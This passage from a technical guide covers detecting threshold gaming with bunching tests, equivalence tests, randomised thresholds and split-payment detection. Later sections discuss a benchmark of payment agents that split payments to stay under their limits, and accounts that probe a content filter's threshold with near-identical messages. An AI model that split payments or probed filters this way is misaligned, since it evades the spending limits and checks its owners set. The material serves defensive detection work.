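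A second test did not use the polynomial. The bank retired the type A threshold in 2020 or 2021, and Jensen and colleagues compared the last month under it with the same period a year later. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value was 0.26, meaning that two samples from one distribution would differ at least this much about a quarter of the time. However, at roughly 4,000 transactions a month, the gap has to reach about three percentage points to be significant, and smurfing 0.5 per cent of transactions would create a gap of less than one point. Launderers who had discovered the secret threshold might also have carried on as before because they hadn't heard that the bank had retired it.

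### Showing that gaming is small

Jensen and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the amount of smurfing because they wanted to know whether it was happening. To show that smurfing is rare, a bank needs an upper limit.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, argues that researchers who use regression discontinuity usually ignore this difference. When a density test gives a non-significant result, they conclude that nobody manipulated the running variable. *A Practical Introduction* likewise counts such a result as evidence that a study's design is valid. But small samples tend to give non-significant results even when manipulation has occurred, so a shop that hoped not to find gaming could make that result more likely by testing one week's claims instead of a year's.

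An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the jump is large until the data rule that out. The analyst first chooses ε, the largest ratio between the densities on the two sides that would be too small to matter. Fitzgerald then uses McCrary's estimate to calculate the interval

θ ± 1.645 × (standard error of θ)

If the whole interval lies between −ln ε and ln ε, the analyst concludes that any jump is negligible.

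Suppose a shop has about 1,000 claims within the bandwidth on each side, and the density just above $500 is 10 per cent lower than just below. Then θ is −0.105, the standard error is about 0.1, and the difference is not significant in an ordinary test. The interval runs from −0.27 to 0.06, so the density above $500 could be as much as 24 per cent lower, which would mean that about 13 per cent of the claims had moved. If the shop can tolerate only 5 per cent, it cannot conclude that gaming is negligible. It would need about 8,200 claims on each side to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion when nobody games the rule.

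Fitzgerald applied the test to 45 datasets from 36 political science papers. In 44 per cent of them, the data could not rule out a 50 per cent jump in density at the cutoff. Many of the samples were small, so this does not show that people manipulated the running variable, only that the data could not exclude it.

Choosing ε takes judgement, and Fitzgerald suggests asking independent experts. A shop could base it on how much it can afford to lose to claims that escape review, and should choose it before seeing the result. Hartman's *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) had proposed a similar test based on the density estimates of Cattaneo and colleagues, but that test gave no usable interval in several of Fitzgerald's datasets. The 2025 version of Fitzgerald's paper adds a method for grouped observations, which would suit a log where one account sends many requests.

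### When only a few requests move

Equivalence tests and ordinary confidence intervals rely on the normal distribution, which describes large counts well but can fail badly when only a few people respond to a threshold. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* proves this and demonstrates it in simulations for people who stop exactly at a tax kink. When the expected number of such people was 2, intervals meant to contain the true response 95 per cent of the time did so about 86 per cent of the time. When the expected number was 0.2, the figure fell to about 18 per cent. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 20,000 made no difference if the expected number stayed the same.

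The failure comes mostly from samples in which nobody stops at the threshold. The estimated response and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval contains only zero. When 0.2 people are expected to stop there, this happens in about 82 per cent of samples.

Exact binomial intervals, which do not use the normal distribution, avoid the problem. Suppose an AI service suspends accounts that make more than 10,000 calls, and none of 1,000 heavy users stops at exactly 10,000. The ordinary interval for the share of heavy users who stop there is zero to zero. The exact 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.3 per cent, because if that share stopped there, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them only about 5 per cent of the time.

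Intervals that reliably contain the true value can be too wide to be useful when events are rare. In the tax simulations, exact intervals contained the true response at least 99.5 per cent of the time in the main set of designs, but when few people responded, the intervals covered nearly the whole range of values under consideration.

Gaming can be hard to detect even in a large cluster at a threshold if most of the cluster would be there anyway. In one simulation, about 502 of 5,000 people were at a tax threshold, but only about two were there because of the tax. Chance alone moves a count of 500 by about 21. A shop with 500 claims for $499.99 likewise could not detect two customers who had lowered their claims to that amount.

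These results concern people at one exact value and do not carry over directly to a histogram bin.

### Watching many thresholds every day

An operator who tests once a year at the 5 per cent level can expect a false alarm about once in twenty years. One who tests 20 thresholds daily at that level can expect an average of one false alarm a day. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

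One correction is to divide the 5 per cent false-alarm rate among all the tests. Twenty thresholds over 365 days make 7,300 tests, so each would use a level of about 0.0007 per cent. The chance of any false alarm in the year is then at most 5 per cent. The excess would have to exceed about 4.35 standard deviations instead of 1.645. With 1,000 requests on each side per day, the test would need about 116 moved requests to detect the gaming 80 per cent of the time. That is 11.6 per cent of the requests on one side, instead of 5.6 per cent.

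Testing monthly instead would combine about 30,000 requests on each side and reduce the number of tests to 240. With the same 5 per cent limit for the year, the operator could then detect gaming of about 1.8 per cent, but might learn of it a month late. A sensible compromise is to divide the 5 per cent between a strict daily test for sudden, large changes, such as those that might follow a leak, and a monthly test for slow ones.

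Retesting a growing total also increases the chance of a false alarm. If the shop adds each day's claims to everything since January and tests the sum at the 5 per cent level, it risks a false alarm every day and is certain to have one if it continues long enough. The shop can avoid this by fixing the test dates in advance and dividing the 5 per cent among them.

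## Checking that the threshold caused the pattern

The 360 extra claims below $500 are too many to be due to chance, but a popular $499 phone could explain them. The table lists four checks, from weakest to strongest, that can separate the rule's effect from causes like this.

| Check | What the shop compares | What it rules out | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo thresholds | $500 with other round amounts | Habits and prices that favour every round amount | A popular product priced just below $500 |
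| Comparison group | Customers under the $500 rule with customers under no such rule | Prices and habits that both groups share | Differences between the groups near $500 |
| Before and after disclosure | Claims before and after customers learned the limit | Anything that stayed the same throughout | Other changes at about the same time |
| Moving the threshold | Claims near the old limit and near the new one | Anything that stays put when the limit moves | Changes that accompany the move |

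The order of the checks assumes that the data for each are equally good. A large, similar comparison group can be more convincing than a before-and-after comparison of two weeks with few requests.

### Placebo thresholds

Nothing changes at a placebo threshold, so a cluster there must have some other cause. In the shop's raw log, the bin just under $500 holds 450 more claims than the fitted line predicts. The bins just under the placebo thresholds of $300 and $400 each hold about 150 more than their neighbours, so the cluster at $500 is about three times as large as those.

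After the correction for price endings, $300 and $400 are no longer independent evidence. The shop chose the figure of 150 to match the excess at those prices, so subtracting it removes that excess regardless of the cause. The $600 mark is a fairer test. After the same subtraction, 940 claims remain between $575 and $600, the number predicted by a line through the bins from $400 to $450.

With only three placebos, $500 would have the largest excess a quarter of the time even if it were no different from the other amounts. Nineteen placebos would reduce that to one time in twenty, but few shops receive enough claims at that many round hundreds. The placebos should also lie well away from $500. The rule reduces the number of claims between $500 and about $575, so a test at $550 would pick up that shortage.

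A former threshold makes a particularly good placebo, because the rule is gone but anything else that attracted people to the number remains. In the Chinese insurance scheme whose yearly cap rose from 600 to 800 yuan, Lu and colleagues tested the old cap on the 2012 data. They estimated a response of 1 yuan, compared with 174 yuan at the real cap, so patients had not been stopping at 600 out of habit or because they liked the number.

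### Requesters whom the threshold does not affect

The same Chinese prefecture ran a separate insurance scheme for urban employees, with far higher caps. Residents' spending clustered at their scheme's cap, which was 600 yuan in one year and 800 yuan in the other, but employees' spending did not cluster at either amount. If clinics had tended to sell courses of treatment that cost 600 yuan, employees' spending should have clustered there too.

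Lu and colleagues allow for employees spending more on average than the other group and for their distribution sloping differently. They estimate these differences from patients below the cap, whose choices the cap does not affect, and assume that the two distributions otherwise have the same shape. An analyst can partly test this assumption by removing the differences in level and slope and checking whether the remaining gap between the groups is flat below the cap. The assumption fails if something other than the cap creates a bump in one group only.

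Suppose the refund shop also runs a site in a neighbouring country, with the same products and prices, where an employee reads every claim. That site receives half as many claims, so the fitted line predicts 510 between $475 and $500. If it receives 585, the excess is 15 per cent, which is about what price endings alone would add. The main site's raw excess is 44 per cent. If the $499 phone had caused that excess, the second site should have received about 735 claims in the same range. The shop can compare the two excesses without correcting for price endings, because both sites have them.

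A company with several purchasing agents may already have comparison groups. If one agent has a $20,000 limit and another has a $50,000 limit, the second agent's orders should show nothing unusual at $20,000.

Sometimes the comparison is between two records of the same population, only one of which affects what people receive. For Colombia's poverty score, Camacho and Conover applied the official formula to answers from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no effect on anyone's benefits. Each survey covered between 9,000 and 20,000 urban households. None of the three distributions had a break at the qualifying score of 47, although the official scores for 2003 had a large one.

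### Before and after disclosure

Local officials in Colombia obtained the formula only after July 1997, several years into the scheme. Camacho and Conover estimated how large the break at a score of 47 was in each year. From 1994 to 1997 the estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The estimate rose to 0.87 in 1998, peaked at 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003.

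They considered other explanations for the change. Colombia had a recession in 1999, when GDP fell by 4.2 per cent, but a recession would lower scores generally without creating a sharp break at 47. The 2003 survey also showed no break. The formula itself might produce more scores just below 47 than just above, so they counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47. Municipalities might have become better at finding poor families, but the number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant.

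Rising demand for low scores is an alternative explanation that is harder to dismiss. In the early years, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify them, and they only gradually learned that the score mattered. Demand therefore probably rose in the same years that officials learned how to produce low scores. The release of the formula explains how cheats could aim so precisely, but the release and the rising demand may both have contributed to the growth of the break after 1998.

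An operator can also compare periods when the incentive differs. Camacho and Conover suspected that mayors lowered scores to win votes. In the six months before an election, municipalities with closer mayoral races had larger breaks at 47. In the preceding six months, and in the same months a year earlier, the closeness of the race made no detectable difference.

A before-and-after comparison is much stronger if some requesters are unaffected by the change. New York allowed such a comparison when it reformed the grading of its high school exit exams in stages. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, estimates how often graders had raised failing scores within reach of the 65-point pass mark to a pass.

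| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% | Own school, with re-scoring of near misses |
| 2011 | 17.2% | 13.0% | Own school, re-scoring banned |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12.3% | Central grading for pilot schools only |
| 2013 | None detected | None detected | Central grading for all |

Between 2011 and 2012 the rate fell by 16.8 points in the pilot schools and by 0.7 points elsewhere, so central grading accounts for a drop of about 16 points. A citywide change in 2012 could not explain the difference. New York did not choose the 164 pilot schools at random, but Dee and colleagues found no sign that it favoured a particular kind of school.

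The larger fall, between 2010 and 2011, is harder to interpret because it happened everywhere at once. The ban on re-scoring came in May 2011, three months after newspapers exposed the practice, so embarrassment may have contributed. Because the fall happened everywhere at once, Dee and colleagues also could not say whether central grading would have ended the manipulation without the earlier ban.

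They also tested one motive using a separate experiment in which New York had linked staff bonuses partly to exam results at randomly chosen schools. Graders at those schools raised 41.3 per cent of the scores within reach, compared with 44.2 per cent at the other schools, so bonuses do not seem to have been the reason. An operator could likewise confirm that the threshold caused a cluster and still be wrong about what requesters wanted.

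A before-and-after comparison also needs enough requests. The Danish bank had too few when it compared a month under an old alert threshold with a month after it retired that threshold.

### Moving the threshold

The phone's price does not change when the shop changes its limit. If the shop lowers the limit from $500 to $400 and the cluster moves to just under $400, almost any cause other than the rule would have to shift by exactly $100 at the same time to explain the move.

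The Chinese cluster passed this test because it moved with the cap. Clustering on New York's exams also shifted with the threshold, though more gradually. The lowest diploma once required 55 points in each core subject, but the state raised that requirement for each year's new students and then abolished the diploma for most of them. From about 2008, clustering at 55 declined and clustering at 65 grew.

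The United States recently ran something like this test on cash transactions, though not for research. In *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (Federal Register, 14 March 2025), FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, ordered businesses such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges near the Mexican border to report cash transactions over $200, instead of the usual $10,000, and to verify the customer's identity. FinCEN expected evasion and encouraged businesses to report customers who tried to stay under $200. It raised the threshold to $1,000 in a second order (Federal Register, 10 September 2025), which it has since renewed twice.

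| In force | Cash transactions to report (up to $10,000) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April to 9 September 2025 | Over $200 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas |
| 10 September 2025 to 6 March 2026 | $1,000 or more | The same, plus two Arizona counties |
| 7 March to 2 September 2026 | $1,000 or more | Parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas |
| 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 | $1,000 or more | Parts of New Mexico and Texas |

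If customers were avoiding the reports, transactions should have clustered at or below $200 until September 2025 and then just below $1,000. The first order did not cover a transaction of exactly $200, but the later ones do cover one of exactly $1,000. Both are popular round sums, so a researcher would also need to compare these transactions with ones from before April 2025 or from outside the area. No published study appears to have measured clustering under any of these orders.

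Businesses report only transactions above the threshold, so FinCEN's files can show a shortage above $1,000 but not the matching cluster below it, which would be visible only in the businesses' own records. The first order helps a little because it captured transactions on both sides of $1,000 for five months before that amount became the threshold.

A shortage above the threshold would also be ambiguous, because losing customers would cause one too. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that opposes the orders, warned that businesses could lose customers who did not want to hand over personal information.

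The September order changed more than the threshold. It also doubled the time for filing a report from 15 days to 30, according to *Deadline Quickly Approaching for Newly Covered MSBs to Comply* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The longer deadline probably matters more to the businesses than to their customers, but businesses under less pressure might enforce the rule differently.

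By March 2026, injunctions had exempted the businesses in the two California counties and some of those in Texas, according to FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026). Welsch (2026), in *Ninth Circuit upholds block on FinCEN US-Mexico border cash reporting rule*, reported that a federal appeals court upheld one of these injunctions in July because FinCEN had probably broken the rules for making regulations. The exempt businesses are a flawed comparison group because litigation, not chance, determined which ones were exempt, and because a customer who wanted to avoid showing identification could walk to one of them.

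Arizona may offer the cleanest test. Its counties never had the $200 threshold. Businesses in Santa Cruz and Yuma counties had to comply with the $1,000 threshold by October 2025, and those in Maricopa and Pima counties by April 2026. FinCEN then left Arizona out of the order that took effect on 3 September 2026. If the threshold affects behaviour, a cluster just below $1,000 should have appeared in each pair of counties around its compliance deadline and faded in all four after September 2026.

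### A randomised threshold for the refund agent

An operator can do what FinCEN could not and choose at random who gets the new threshold. The shop assigns half of its accounts to a $400 limit and tells those customers about it. The other half keep the $500 limit. (Operators can also vary thresholds secretly to deter gaming, but here the customers have to know their limit, since the purpose is to see whether they respond to it.)

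Suppose each group sends half as many claims as the shop's original log contained, and customers respond to a $400 limit much as they did to the $500 one. The expected raw counts are as follows.

| Claim amount | $500 group | $400 group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $375–$400 | 625 | 785 | +160 |
| $400–$425 | 540 | 410 | −130 |
| $475–$500 | 735 | 585 | −150 |
| $500–$525 | 380 | 500 | +120 |

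If the phone had caused the cluster, both groups would have about 735 claims between $475 and $500. Both groups buy the same products at the same prices, so the shop can compare them without fitting a curve or correcting for price endings. The difference of 150 claims is an estimate of how many the $500 rule put in that bin, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 80 to 220. This estimate rests on far fewer assumptions than those from the polynomial.

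The shop should write down its decision rule before the experiment starts. A reasonable rule is to conclude that the threshold caused the cluster only if the $400 group has significantly more claims between $375 and $400 and significantly fewer between $475 and $500, each in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If the limit affected no one, the results would pass both tests by chance in only about 1 in 400 experiments. In the example, both differences are more than four times the typical chance variation. The shop needs a true difference of about 100 claims in each bin to have an 80 per cent chance of passing both tests.

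The shop can allow for customers who file many claims by shuffling the group labels among accounts, say 10,000 times, and recalculating the difference each time. The real difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled differences are at least as large.

Both tests are necessary because the announcement itself could create a cluster under $400. Some customers who had never heard of a limit would learn of one and start to game it. If a cluster appeared under $400 while the one under $500 stayed the same size in both groups, the shop would know that customers will game a limit they have been told about, but the old cluster would need another explanation.

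A drop in claims under $500 would not be conclusive on its own either. A $480 claim now faces review in the $400 group, so some customers will split it or give up. But claims just above $500 should also increase, because customers who used to lower a $510 claim to $499.99 no longer gain anything by doing so and should go back to claiming the original amount. This is why the count between $500 and $525 rises from 380 to 500. If the cluster consisted of invented claims, it would disappear without raising that count.

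### What can mislead the experiment

Randomisation protects the shop from most coincidences, since a sale on phones, for example, would affect both groups equally. But the experiment itself can cause changes that randomisation doesn't protect against. The lower limit sends about 2,000 more claims to the employee. If waiting times rise as a result, customers in the $500 group also have more reason to avoid review, and their cluster grows. The shop should add enough staff to keep the wait constant, or at least record waiting times.

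Customers may also learn the new limit slowly. In Colombia the break at 47 nearly doubled in the three years after it appeared. If only half of the shop's gamers had noticed the $400 limit, the differences under $400 and $500 would shrink to about 80 and 75, and the experiment would miss the gaming more than half the time. To allow for this, the shop can decide in advance to start counting some weeks after the announcement. It should not drop customers who never opened the message, because people who open such messages probably differ from those who don't, and only the full groups are comparable.

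Customers in different groups may share what they know. If a forum reports that the limit is now $400, some customers in the $500 group will aim below $400 too. If a third of the gamers in that group did this, the differences between the groups would fall to a little over 100 claims just under $400 and about 100 just under $500, which is barely enough to detect. Such leaks make the shop more likely to miss gaming than to detect gaming that isn't there. The shop can spot them because the $500 group's claims just under $400 rise above their level before the experiment.

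A customer with an account in each group could use the one with the higher limit. Assigning whole households to a group, by delivery address or payment card, prevents most of this. Software agents are harder to handle, because a shopping assistant that files claims for thousands of customers may use a single limit for all of them, whichever group they are in. The shop could put every account that uses the same assistant in the same group, but if three assistants handled most of the claims, the experiment would in effect have only three participants.

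Honest customers with claims between $400 and $500 also lose out, because they wait for an employee while identical customers get their money at once. Waiting for a refund does little harm, but other thresholds can matter a great deal. Lu and colleagues estimated that, in the Chinese scheme, patients who would have spent well past the cap cut their outpatient visits from 15.7 a year to 6.7. An operator whose system decides about medical care or benefits should be far more reluctant to give anyone a worse threshold for a test.

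The shop could avoid making anyone wait longer by raising the limit to $600 for the random half instead of lowering it. If the threshold caused the cluster, it should move from just under $500 to just under $600. But the agent would pay about 2,000 claims between $500 and $600 without review. If 5 per cent of them were for undamaged goods, the shop could lose up to about $55,000, and more if the higher limit attracted invented claims.

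## Linking split and repeated requests

Suppose forty customers each split a $1,200 refund claim into three claims of $400. The number of claims in the $400 to $425 bin rises from 1,080 to 1,200, but the counts just below and just above the $500 threshold don't change, so a test that compares them gives the same result as before.

The split claims also distort the estimate of shading. The shop uses the bin from $400 to $425 to fit the line that predicts the bins around $500. With 1,200 claims in that bin, the line becomes steeper. The estimated excess below $500 falls from 360 claims to about 276, even though more customers are gaming the rule, and the estimated missing mass rises from 360 to about 402.

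An analyst who happened to examine that bin might notice 120 claims for exactly $400.00, since few prices end in .00. But a customer who files separate claims for a camera, a lens and a tripod leaves no round numbers. To find split requests reliably, the shop has to combine related claims before it counts anything.

### Totals per order, account and day

The order number is the most reliable link between the pieces of a split request. When the shop adds up the claims on each order, the forty refunds show up at $1,200 again.

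The shop can also use order totals to test for splitting. Honest customers sometimes file several claims on one order, perhaps because a second item breaks later. An honest customer whose claims total $510 has about as much reason to do this as one whose claims total $490, so the number of orders with several claims should change smoothly as the total passes $500. If the shop finds 20 such orders with totals from $475 to $500 and 50 with totals from $500 to $525, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would put about 35 on each side, typically give or take four. Shading does not affect this comparison, because a customer who lowers a single claim still files only one.

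If requests from a payment agent carry no order number, the operator has to add up everything an account requested within some period. A longer period catches slower splitting but combines more unrelated requests. A customer who files four honest claims a year at random times has about a 1 per cent chance of filing another within a day of any given claim, and about a 28 per cent chance within 30 days. The period should also roll forward with each request. With totals per calendar day, two $450 claims at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. count towards different days, while a rolling 24-hour total adds them together.

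*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for payments by software agents that limits total spending over the past 24 hours, the past seven days and the calendar month. If a payment would push any of these totals over its limit, the protocol refers the payment to the agent's owner. The protocol checks the total and reserves the money in a single step so that two simultaneous payments can't both pass against the same remaining budget. A sub-agent's spending also counts against the budget of the agent that created it, so dividing a purchase among sub-agents does not reduce the total. The protocol keeps a separate total for each currency and never converts between them, so an operator would have to convert the amounts to detect splitting across currencies. Wang explains how to test the protocol's checks but gives no measurements of how well they work.

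### Five transfers of $4,800

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give an example of a rule that combines a total with a count. A company requires a second approval for transfers of $5,000 or more. An attacker sends five transfers of $4,800 to one destination within 30 minutes, totaling $24,000.

A rule that checks each transfer alone allows all five. A second check, which compares the agent's recent mix of actions with its usual mix, also raises no alarm. After four transfers the difference is about 0.002 bits, below the alarm level of 0.085. A few extra transfers barely change the mix, and the check ignores amounts and destinations.

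The rule that stops the attacker applies when at least three transfers go to the same destination, each is below the threshold, and together they reach it. The table compares this rule with a plain running total.

| Transfer | Running total | Has the total reached $5,000? | Are all three conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,800 | No | No |
| 2 | $9,600 | Yes | No |
| 3 | $14,400 | Yes | Yes |
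| 4 | $19,200 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | $24,000 | Yes | Yes |

In the published example, the first four transfers pass and the rule blocks the fifth, so the company loses $19,200. But the rule's conditions are already met at the third transfer. Checking them before every transfer would limit the loss to $9,600, and using the plain running total would limit it to $4,800.

The minimum of three avoids flagging people who make two honest payments in a row, but it would miss a $900 refund split into two claims of $450. The conditions also have no time limit, so if the company applied them to a whole year of transfers, they would flag a tenant who pays $1,700 in rent every month. Marín and Chaudhary based the example on assumed figures and have not measured how often the rule catches real splitting or blocks honest payments.

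### Cumulative sums

Splitting can also spread slowly through a shop, with only a few more cases each day than usual. A cumulative sum is a good way to detect a small rise that lasts. Each day, the shop counts the orders whose claims are each under $500 but total $500 or more. It then updates a running sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the day's count, and k is a reference value slightly above the usual count. The shop raises an alarm when S exceeds a chosen level, h. Because S never falls below zero, a quiet month cannot offset a later rise.

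Suppose the usual count is 4, k is 5 and h is 10. Counts of 7, 8, 6, 9 and 7 on successive days add 2, 3, 1, 4 and 2 to the sum, which reaches 12 on the fifth day and triggers the alarm. Even a count of 9 would occur by chance about once in seven weeks, so no single day would have been convincing.

A higher h makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. The shop can choose h by running the calculation on counts from before customers knew the limit and seeing how often the alarm would have sounded.

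The shop can apply the same formula to a single account, in dollars. It adds each claim to the sum and subtracts, say, $5 a day. An account that claims $400 and then another $400 five weeks later reaches $625, although no 30-day total would include both claims. Frequent shoppers need a larger daily subtraction, which the shop can base on their past claims. New customers have no past claims, and Srivastava and Paul note that checks based on history therefore cannot simply refuse requests that lack it.

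### Accounts that belong together

A customer with three accounts can file a $400 claim from each and keep every account's total under $500. Wang acknowledges a similar gap in the payment protocol, which checks each agent separately and so cannot detect agents that work together. The shop needs evidence that the accounts belong to the same person or group.

The payee is usually the strongest evidence, because the money has to arrive somewhere. If three accounts send their refunds to one bank card, they probably belong to one person or household. A shared device is weaker evidence, because many people may file claims from the same library computer or through the same shopping assistant.

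Timing is weak evidence unless something else connects the accounts. A shop that receives 1,000 claims a day, spread evenly, will have about 350 pairs of claims in the same minute by chance. But three claims within five minutes from accounts that share a delivery address are more suspicious than three claims from the same address over a year.

Links can also join strangers through a chain of accounts. If accounts A and B share a card, B and C share an address, and C and D share a device, a program that follows every link will treat all four as one customer. The address of a warehouse that forwards parcels abroad could join thousands of unrelated people. The shop can avoid this by ignoring any identifier that more than, say, ten accounts share, though it might then miss a large group of fraudsters.

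Families share cards and addresses too, so a link between accounts is not evidence of gaming. The test for orders with several claims also works here. If families happen to file separate claims, linked groups with totals just above $500 should be about as common as groups with totals just below it.

### Scores based on networks of accounts

Money launderers often pass split payments through other people's accounts. In *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025) score each bank account by how closely the transfers around it match this pattern. In the simplest case, one account pays several intermediaries, who all pay the same final account.

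To score an account, the method looks at the accounts one step away (the possible intermediaries) and two steps away (the possible destinations). It calculates the share of possible links between these two groups that exist. The pattern should not contain links within either group, so the method calculates the same share for links within each group and subtracts a weighted average of the two. The resulting score lies between −1 and 1.

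If account A pays B, C and D, and all three pay E, every possible link between the intermediaries and E exists. The intermediaries do not pay each other, so A's score is 1. If B also pays C, one of the three possible links among the intermediaries exists, and the score falls to 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A refund shop could build a similar network, in which the claiming accounts link the card that paid for the orders to the card that receives the refunds.

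Deprez and colleagues tested the score on 66 artificial networks with planted laundering. One measure was how often a randomly chosen laundering account scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which would be 50 per cent for guessing. The average was 72 per cent, but it fell to 41 per cent when the planted scheme used accounts already in the network instead of new ones. A decision tree that also used the scores of neighbouring accounts reached 89 per cent overall and 74 per cent for existing accounts, but it needed labelled examples of laundering to learn from.

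The score performed much worse on a more realistic simulation of 515,080 bank accounts. Of the 1,000 accounts with the highest scores, 16 were laundering money, compared with the four or five expected by chance. A neural network that also used the amounts and numbers of transactions found 717 in its own top 1,000. It too needed labelled examples, which a shop that has just started looking for splitting will not have.

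Deprez and colleagues note that their method assumes access to all transactions. In their simulation, a single bank could see on average only 7 per cent of the network within two steps of its clients, which made the score unreliable. Pooling the data of the 50 largest banks raised that share to 42 per cent and returned the results to the modest level reached with the full data. They also note that the method considers only one layer of intermediaries and does not use amounts or timing.

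The score leaves out payment amounts, which matters most for an operator with a threshold. An account gets the same score whether each payment is $20 or $4,800, just under a $5,000 threshold. The score can help the operator decide which accounts' payments to add together, but the operator still has to compare the total with the threshold.

### A benchmark for agents that split payments

Srivastava and Paul measured how well software detects splitting by payment agents. Their benchmark, Agentic Commerce Bench (September 2026), covers twenty kinds of improper payment, such as payments that exceed an agent's limits and overcharges by sellers. They generated the payments from data on 1,647 services and 1,068 real completed payments. Each test case is a session, which consists of one agent's series of actions and the reasons it gave for them.

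The researchers set the alarm levels using only clean sessions, so that the detectors would flag at most 10 per cent of them for review, and then tested the detectors on new sessions. The detectors flagged 53 per cent of the 30 test sessions in which an agent split payments to stay under its limit, compared with 6.5 per cent of 1,821 clean sessions.

With only 30 sessions, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 34 to 72 per cent. If one session in 100 involved splitting, a detector with the measured rates would be correct in about one of every 13 sessions it flagged. That would fall to about one in 20 if the true detection rate were 34 per cent, and rise to about one in 10 if it were 72 per cent.

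Detection also depended on how many clean sessions the operator was willing to flag. Across all kinds of attack, the detectors caught 44 per cent when up to 10 per cent of clean sessions could be flagged, and 69 per cent when up to 20 per cent could be.

Among attacks that kept each payment within the rules, the detectors flagged 89 per cent of sessions in which an agent gradually increased its payments, but none of the 27 in which it rotated among payees. An operator who adds up payments only by payee would probably miss rotation too, and should also keep a total for each agent.

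Srivastava and Paul also examined whether operators would have the information that such detectors need. All 1,068 real settlements identified the agent, but only about five (0.47 per cent) recorded the session. They therefore ran each detector twice, once with a history that restarted at each session and once with a history that followed the agent across sessions. The detection rates agreed to three decimal places, so recording only the agent's identity did not reduce detection in this benchmark.

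An agent may also reveal its plan in its written reasoning. Srivastava and Paul tested garak, a widely used security scanner, on a sentence in which an agent planned to split a payment into three to stay under its limit. The scanner's jailbreak detectors, which look for attempts to switch off a model's safety rules, scored the sentence 0. They scored a standard jailbreak 1, so the scanner was working. A language model that judged the same texts gave the splitting plan 0.95 and the jailbreak 0, but in the wider test it wrongly flagged 13 per cent of legitimate reasoning. A jailbreak scanner may therefore miss plans to split payments.

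All the sessions are artificial, and the splitting in them follows fixed patterns, so real agents might be easier or harder to catch. Srivastava and Paul tested their own detectors, and they work at Gordon AI, an agent payments company.

### Repeated messages near a filter's threshold

Once an operator has linked a requester's claims, a search for a dollar limit is fairly easy to recognise because the amounts close in on one value. Marín and Chaudhary include a rule that flags steadily rising amounts sent to one destination. The search by halving described in the first section moves down as well as up, so the operator should also check whether the change from one amount to the next keeps shrinking.

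A content filter's log contains no amounts to compare, so the operator has to link messages by their similarity. Suppose one account sends twelve nearly identical messages in ten minutes, and the filter scores some above its threshold of 0.8 and others below. A histogram would show them as twelve unrelated messages, but grouped together they suggest that someone is testing the filter.

A novelist who edits a blocked paragraph and resubmits it also leaves similar messages on both sides of the threshold. The operator can estimate how often ordinary editing does this by looking for runs of similar messages on both sides of a placebo threshold, such as 0.6, where the system makes no decision. If runs around the real threshold of 0.8 are much longer or more frequent, they need an explanation other than ordinary editing.

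The main methods for finding such runs come from research on image classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a detector that stores every image it receives. It uses a neural network that places similar images close together, and flags a new image if its average distance to the most similar stored images is too small. The researchers set the cutoff to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary training images. At that rate, a filter handling a million messages a day would produce about 1,000 false alarms daily.

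Later detectors differ mainly in how they measure similarity. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), one of them, Blacklight, compares hashes of an image's coarsened pixels and cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as zero. A filter's operator who logs only a hash of each whole message can detect exact repeats but not near-repeats, because changing one word produces a completely different hash.

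The memory also has to cover all accounts and last beyond the first detection. *MalProtect* (2023), a study of attacks on malware detectors, notes that inspecting each account separately limits what a defender can detect. The 2019 detector cleared its memory after every detection to save computing time. In *Blacklight*'s (2020) tests, that detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in each attack.

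A shared memory can cause false alarms on text, because thousands of honest people may send almost the same message, such as a request to summarise an email. Most of these messages will score far below the 0.8 threshold, so the operator can avoid most of the false alarms by flagging only groups of similar messages with scores on both sides of it.

### Tests on whole batches of messages

Some detectors examine the pattern of distances between messages instead of looking for close matches. *PRADA* (2018) aims to detect people who copy a model by collecting its answers to many queries. It assumes that the distances between an ordinary client's queries follow a bell curve and raises an alarm when a client's distances depart too far from that curve.

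This assumption seems to fail for text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied PRADA's original method to text queries. It flagged 51.6 per cent of ordinary users and 49.0 per cent of attackers, so its alarms did not help tell the two groups apart.

Their own detector compares a batch of 1,500 recent messages with earlier messages that the operator trusts. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then calculates

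D = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the trusted messages) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

D is close to zero if both sets contain the same mix of messages. To set the alarm level, the operator repeatedly compares batches of trusted messages with each other and picks a value that D rarely exceeds. This requires no examples of attacks.

| Share of attack messages in the batch | Batches that raised an alarm |
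|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

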